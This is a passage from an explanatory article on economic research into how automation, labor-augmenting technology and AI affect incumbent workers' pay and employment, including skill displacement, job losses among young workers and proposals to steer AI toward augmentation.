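If this explanation is right, the workers most skilled in the old technology should lose the most. Two rough indicators of that skill are age and pay relative to others in the same job. Labor-augmenting technology has almost no effect on the earnings of incumbents aged 25 to 35, but it lowers the earnings of those aged 45 to 55 by about 1.8 percent. For the top 5 percent of earners in an occupation and industry, it lowers earnings by 4.6 percent. For the bottom quarter, the estimated loss is 0.9 percent, which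 is not clearly different from zero.

Losses from labor-saving technology do not follow this pattern. They are 2.1 percent for the bottom quarter and 2.6 percent for the top 5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the research, *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021), attributed losses among low-paid workers to automation and losses among the highest-paid to obsolete skills. The newer estimates support the explanation for the highest-paid workers' losses, but suggest that automation harms workers at all levels of pay within a job.

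The best-paid workers may lose for other reasons, such as having had a lucky year, working for a generous employer, or belonging to a union. The team therefore ranked workers by two years of earnings instead of one, adjusted for the average pay at their firm, and accounted for union membership in a smaller sample. The top 5 percent still lost between 3.6 and 5.0 percent. Age explains little of the pattern, because the top 5 percent are on average only about three years older than the bottom quarter. Skill is a good explanation for what remains, although the team infers it from pay rather than observing it directly.

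The model understates the losses at the top. It predicts a fall of 3.0 percent for the top 5 percent, compared with the estimated 4.6 percent, even though the team gave that estimate extra weight when choosing the model's parameter values.

The evidence that losses from labor-augmenting technology rise with age and pay is much stronger than the evidence that the average incumbent loses. The instrumental variable estimate of the average loss is 1.2 percent, with a standard error of 0.9, so the true effect could be zero or a small gain. With the same method, the top 5 percent by pay lose 4.0 percentage points more than the bottom quarter, with a standard error of 1.0, and the oldest group loses 1.4 points more than the youngest, with a standard error of 0.4.

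The lack of data on adoption also affects these estimates. The team dates each technology by the year its patent was granted, typically three years after the application. If a firm was already using the invention by then, its workers' baseline earnings include some of the effect. Workers at a firm that never used the invention still count as exposed to it. Both errors would usually make the estimated effects too small.

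The industry that uses an invention may also differ from the one that patents it. When the team assigned part of each information and communication technology patent to the industries that buy from the inventor's industry, the average loss from labor-augmenting technology was 1.1 percent, with a standard error of 0.7. The top 5 percent still lost 4.3 percent.

Timing could also bias the results if inventors target workers whose pay is unusually high and about to fall anyway. The team tested whether workers' earnings growth predicts their later exposure and found little sign that it does.

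### How much of the loss comes from losing a job

An average loss of 2 percent could mean that everyone earns 2 percent less, or that a few people lose much of their income. To see which is closer, the team counts workers as having lost a job if they leave their employer within five years and their earnings growth is in the bottom fifth for that year. About 18 percent of workers meet this definition, and their earnings fall by roughly 60 percent on average.

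Moving from the median to the 90th percentile of exposure to labor-saving technology raises the chance of such a job loss by 1.1 percentage points, which accounts for about half of the average fall in incumbents' earnings. The same increase in exposure to labor-augmenting technology barely changes the chance for workers in the bottom half of pay for their job, but raises it by 3.8 points for the top 5 percent. Job loss accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in this top group's earnings.

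The definition of job loss is imperfect because it relies on a fall in earnings, which the job losses are then supposed to explain. It also cannot distinguish a layoff from a decision to leave. The tax records cover only wages from employers, so an engineer who quit to run a successful consultancy would look much like one who could not find work. This matters most for highly paid professionals, who also have the largest estimated losses.

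### Gains for other workers in the industry

These estimates compare workers within an industry, so they leave out any benefit the whole industry shares. If technology makes an industry more productive, the industry can sell more and need more workers of every kind, including people whose tasks have not changed. To measure this effect, Kogan and colleagues compare industries within the same broad sector.

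Workers' earnings grow by about 2.5 percent more over five years in industries whose overall exposure to the two types of technology is one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between industries. The instrumental variable estimate is 2.6 percent. The team cannot tell which type produces the gain, because industries with high exposure to one nearly always have high exposure to the other.

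In the same regression, moving to the 90th percentile of exposure causes incumbents a direct loss of 2.8 percent for labor-saving technology and 2.0 percent for labor-augmenting technology. A worker with high exposure to labor-augmenting technology could therefore gain slightly overall in an industry that is also one standard deviation more exposed, while a worker with high exposure to both types would still lose. For the top 5 percent, the industry gain would offset only about half of the 4.6 percent direct loss.

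The industry gain is harder to establish than the direct losses. An industry growing for other reasons may both patent more and pay more, and controlling for that growth would also remove the gain the team wants to measure.

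## Whether AI complements or replaces workers

The earnings records behind these estimates end in 2016, before AI had spread far. In the October 2023 draft of their paper, Kogan and colleagues used their calibrated model to forecast how AI would change the pay of people already in each occupation. The main text of the November 2025 revision omits this forecast, but the forecast shows what their theory implies for AI and how much that depends on the assumptions.

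### A forecast from 2023

For this exercise, the team classified tasks by asking GPT-4 whether AI could do each one with only limited human help, allowing for AI's likely progress over the next decade. This replaced the division between routine and non-routine tasks. They assumed that AI would replace labor in tasks where the answer was yes and complement it in all the others. They used a second question to identify the tasks for which cheap AI tools were likely to spread soon, and counted only these toward an occupation's exposure.

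The table gives the predicted percentage change in incumbents' earnings over five years, relative to other workers.

| | Automation | Productivity | Skill displacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative workers | −6.9 | +6.8 | −8.6 | −8.7 |
| Bank tellers | −12.6 | +2.6 | −3.2 | −13.2 |
| Customer service representatives | −3.1 | +12.4 | −15.6 | −6.3 |
| Personal financial advisors | 0.0 | +12.3 | −15.5 | −3.1 |
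| All workers | −2.7 | +5.0 | −6.2 | −4.0 |

Office and administrative workers, about a tenth of the workforce, have the largest predicted loss of any broad group, at 8.7 percent. The effects of automation and higher productivity almost cancel out for them, so nearly all of the loss comes from the assumption that their existing skills lose value when AI changes the work.

The team based the strength of skill displacement on earlier technologies. In the model, it is always about 1.26 times the productivity gain, so AI that complements an occupation's work always lowers the pay of workers already in that occupation. The team warns that this may be too pessimistic, because AI is a new kind of technology and few workers have skills tied to an older version of it. Without skill displacement, the average worker would gain about 2 percent instead of losing 4 percent.

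The overall size of the effects is also an assumption. The team set it so that the worst-affected occupation, bank tellers, would lose 10 percent over five years before any skill displacement. They based this on order clerks, whose relative pay fell at about that rate after online shopping arrived. If they had chosen 5 percent, every figure in the table would be half as large. They say they are more confident in the ranking of occupations than in the size of the losses.

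Customer service representatives rank third among the occupations that AI complements most, which is questionable because chatbots can answer many customers' questions without them. If we put the occupation's figures into the model's equation for employment, the number of representatives should grow by 8 to 9 percent over five years relative to employment in other occupations.

### When AI takes over only part of a job

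Three of the four researchers have since used the customer service chatbot as an example of technology that reduces demand for an occupation, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller, 2025). The paper covers 2010 to 2023, so its results mostly predate generative AI, the kind that writes text and code.

The team used online resumes, rather than patents, to find out what firms were doing with AI. They looked for employees who described building AI systems for their employer, and used a language model to extract more than a million specific uses, such as forecasting fraud in home lending. They compared the text of each use with about 20,000 job tasks in a Department of Labor database. This method misses AI that firms buy ready-made, but it comes much closer to measuring adoption than patents do.

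When a firm's AI uses resembled a task, the firm later listed the skills for that task less often in its job advertisements. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced relative demand for those skills by 2 percent. Seegmiller and co-authors therefore treat all of these uses as replacing labor in the tasks they resemble, and they have no separate class for augmenting technology. In their research, AI can help an occupation only indirectly.

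One way is for workers to shift their effort to other tasks. To capture this, the team calculates two figures for each occupation in each firm:

average exposure = Σ ωⱼ ξⱼ

concentration = Σ ωⱼ (ξⱼ − average exposure)²

Here ξ is the share of the firm's AI uses that match task j, and ω is the task's importance in the job. The team multiplies both figures by the logarithm of one plus the firm's number of AI uses.

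Suppose a job has four equally important tasks. If 10 percent of the firm's AI uses match each task, average exposure is 0.1 and concentration is zero. If 40 percent match one task and none match the others, average exposure is still 0.1, but concentration is 0.03. In the second case, workers can hand that one task to AI and spend more time on the other three, which makes them more productive. Customer service agents have much less other work to move to when a chatbot handles most of their job than workers do when software files their expense reports.

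Firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't, so the team needed an outside source of variation in AI adoption. They used the universities each firm hired from in 2005–2009. State Street and BNY Mellon are similar financial firms, but State Street hired mostly from universities in New England and BNY Mellon from those in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If one group of universities later produced more AI specialists, the firm with ties to it could adopt AI more cheaply. To predict which occupations a firm's AI would affect, the team looked at how all other firms used AI.

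With this method, a typical increase in average exposure reduces a firm's employment in an occupation by 10 to 16 percent over five years, while a typical increase in concentration raises it by 7.5 to 9 percent. A typical increase in a firm's AI adoption also raises its total employment by about 7 percent, which creates jobs even in some occupations where AI has taken over tasks.

These forces largely offset one another. Within firms, employment in the highest-paid occupations, which are the most exposed, falls by about 3 percent relative to the least exposed ones. Once the team accounts for the faster growth of firms that use AI, these occupations' share of total employment rises slightly. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lose nearly 2 percent of their employment share over five years. Food preparation's share also falls, although AI does few of its tasks, because restaurants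 adopt little AI and grow more slowly than firms that adopt more.

The evidence that AI reduces demand for the tasks it resembles is stronger than the evidence on concentration. The ordinary regression estimates for concentration are 1.3 to 1.9 percent, several times smaller than the instrumental variable ones. The team attributes the gap to measurement error, which is plausible because many firms have only a few AI uses to measure. The hiring ties could also reflect the quality of a firm's management, though the results hold when the team drops the 50 universities that produce the most AI workers. The small net effect is measured in shares of employment, so total employment may not grow at all if firms with AI grow by taking customers from those without it.

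### A projection for the next decade

Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, apply the same approach to patents and occupations since the nineteenth century. They find that over the twentieth century, technology shifted demand toward occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. They project that AI will partly reverse this over the next decade, with demand for the most educated occupations falling by 0.65 percent a year relative to the least educated, or about 6 percent in total. They project the worst outcome for clerical and technical jobs, where demand falls by 0.85 percent a year relative to mid-wage occupations.

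The reversal follows largely from what the team assumes AI can do. They treat cognitive tasks that take less than a year to learn as fully exposed, and those that take one to five years as half exposed. They also assume that the price of AI falls by 14 percent a year, as computer prices did. With another measure of which tasks AI can do, the relative decline for the most educated occupations nearly doubles, to 1.21 percent a year. The projection allows for new products but leaves out new tasks, which are central to augmentation in the model by Autor and colleagues. It also leaves out AI that makes workers themselves more capable, a possibility the team calls "perhaps highly speculative".

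Early evidence on pay is more favorable. *Labor, Despite AI* (slides by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, including Seegmiller, July 2026) links a Census Bureau survey of firms to workers' tax records. It follows firms that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022 and compares workers in the most exposed tenth of occupations with their colleagues. The exposed workers' wages grew 2 to 3 percent faster after adoption, and these workers were no more likely to lose their jobs.

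This is the opposite of what Kogan's team found for incumbents and earlier technologies, but it is an average, and the results varied by firm. At adopting firms that cut their workforce, exposed workers lost roughly 6 to 7 percent relative to their colleagues, though such firms were a small minority. In the 2022 survey, 37 percent of firms using AI said they meant to automate tasks done by workers, but only 6 percent said AI had reduced their headcount, while 11 percent said AI had increased it. The wage records end in 2023, which is too early to show much about chatbots or AI that writes software.

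### Fewer jobs for young workers

The most current evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They find no widespread loss of jobs to AI. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. Older workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes from less hiring of young people, and base pay has hardly changed.

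Brynjolfsson's team separates automation from augmentation by looking at how people use AI. Anthropic publishes an index that classifies some conversations with its model Claude as automating a task and others as augmenting the person doing it. Asking Claude to write a whole report would be automation, and working through a draft with it would be augmentation. The team estimates how each kind of use relates to employment, holding the other kind and total use constant. For workers aged 22 to 25, a typical increase in automating use is associated with about 10 percent lower employment growth (standard error 1.8). Augmenting use has no clear relationship with their employment, but is associated with 2.4 percent higher growth for workers aged 41 to 49 (standard error 1.0).

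This is a more direct test than matching texts, because it uses what people ask AI to do. But the main version of the index dates from March 2025, more than two years after the period begins, so some firms may have turned to AI for junior work after cutting junior hiring for other reasons. The index also covers only one company's model. And delegating a whole task to Claude can make an experienced worker more productive as well as replace a junior one.

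Skill displacement should mainly hurt people with long experience, so it does not easily explain losses among the young. Schmidt and colleagues found the expected pattern with earlier technologies. In one of their comparisons, a typical increase in average exposure reduced employment growth by 11.4 percent among workers aged 46 to 65, but by a statistically uncertain 2.4 percent among those aged 16 to 25. They expected younger workers to cope better with AI too, because younger workers can learn new skills more easily.

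Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks and manuals, while complementing tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. Recent graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. If so, AI makes some skills obsolete but not the ones that took longest to acquire. Their evidence is thin, because although young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, this relationship is not significant once they control for education.

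Both sets of findings may also be right, because the studies measure different things. Kogan's team studied the pay of people who already had jobs, so it could not count graduates whom firms never hired. Brynjolfsson's team counts jobs and base salaries, so it could miss a fall in senior staff's bonuses.

It is also too early to attribute the shortfall to AI, and Brynjolfsson's team does not claim to have shown that AI caused it. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, rising by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom. The other 17 came after late 2022, and a return to normal does not explain them.

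Education is harder to account for because exposed occupations employ many more graduates. When the team controls for it, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9, with a standard error of 5. The control may remove part of AI's real effect if AI replaces what colleges teach, or it may remove the effect of something else that has hurt graduates. The gap is also much smaller in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2 points in that survey, which is not clearly different from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data, which overrepresents large firms.

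AI is a plausible cause because the gap has kept widening and is linked to the use of AI to automate work. But the national survey gives good reason to doubt that the effect is as large nationwide as in the payroll data.

### Can AI do non-routine work alone?

Kogan and colleagues assumed that machines could not do non-routine tasks alone, because programmers could not write out every step. That was sensible for conventional software, but modern AI learns from examples without anyone writing out the steps. The researchers have already moved away from this assumption in their work on AI. The 2023 forecast used GPT-4's assessments of what AI could do, and the later projection used how long cognitive tasks take to learn.

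By 2025, AI could do some non-routine work at a very high level, so the assumption that machines can do only routine work no longer holds as a general rule. That July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, earning gold-medal scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite software engineering tests on which AI's score rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. On another test, of economically valuable tasks, AI did at least as well as industry professionals nearly half of the time.

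AI won't necessarily lower the pay of people who do non-routine work. In the model used by Kogan's team, better technology raises pay for these tasks as long as the elasticity of substitution, about 0.9 in the decades they studied, stays below the elasticity of demand, about 1.2. If AI pushes the elasticity of substitution above the elasticity of demand, cheaper AI will reduce pay instead. Schmidt and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 4.6 for the tasks that AI can do, which makes AI a very close substitute for labor, though their model also differs in other ways.

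Chequer and colleagues simulate an economy in which firms need data from workers to train AI, and AI complements the skills it cannot copy. Even if AI becomes 90 percent cheaper to adopt or the share of skills it can automate rises ninefold, long-run unemployment stays at or below 6.3 percent, partly because workers retrain. But if the share rises ninefold and AI is also a perfect substitute for the remaining skills, unemployment reaches about 15 percent. The team estimated the degree of complementarity from wage gains at firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022, so the lower unemployment estimate depends on today's AI being like the AI of that time. Firms may also need less data from workers for tasks such as coding, where a computer can check many of the answers.

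### Steering AI toward augmentation

If AI can either replace or complement workers, governments and developers could try to encourage AI that complements them. Brynjolfsson argued for this in an earlier essay, *The Turing Trap* (2022). He argues that workers lose bargaining power when a machine can replace them but keep it when the machine makes them more capable. He also argues that augmentation can create more value in the long run, because it makes new products and services possible, and that technologists, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to automate. If these premises are right, markets left alone will produce too much automation.

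Such a policy also requires knowing in advance which AI will augment workers, which is hard when the same researchers have classified customer service work as both augmented and automated. The findings by Hampole and colleagues suggest that a government could instead favor tools that take over a small part of a job, since AI that replaces labor in a few tasks can still be good for an occupation. But a firm can buy several such tools, and together they may cover most of the work.

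The effect on workers also depends on which tasks AI takes over. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that a job combines expert and inexpert tasks. As Schmidt and colleagues summarize the argument, automating the inexpert tasks can reduce employment and raise wages, because the remaining work demands more expertise. Automating the expert tasks can lower wages. A policy to protect pay could therefore reduce employment, and supporters of steering would have to decide whether they care more about pay or jobs.

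Chequer and colleagues propose insurance, which does not require predicting an invention's effects. In their model, the best policy is a tax of about 0.7 percent on firms' profits and data sales, which funds a payment of about $120,000 to a worker whose job AI has fully automated. They assume that only one in ten of these workers receives the payment, because it is hard to verify that AI caused a job loss.
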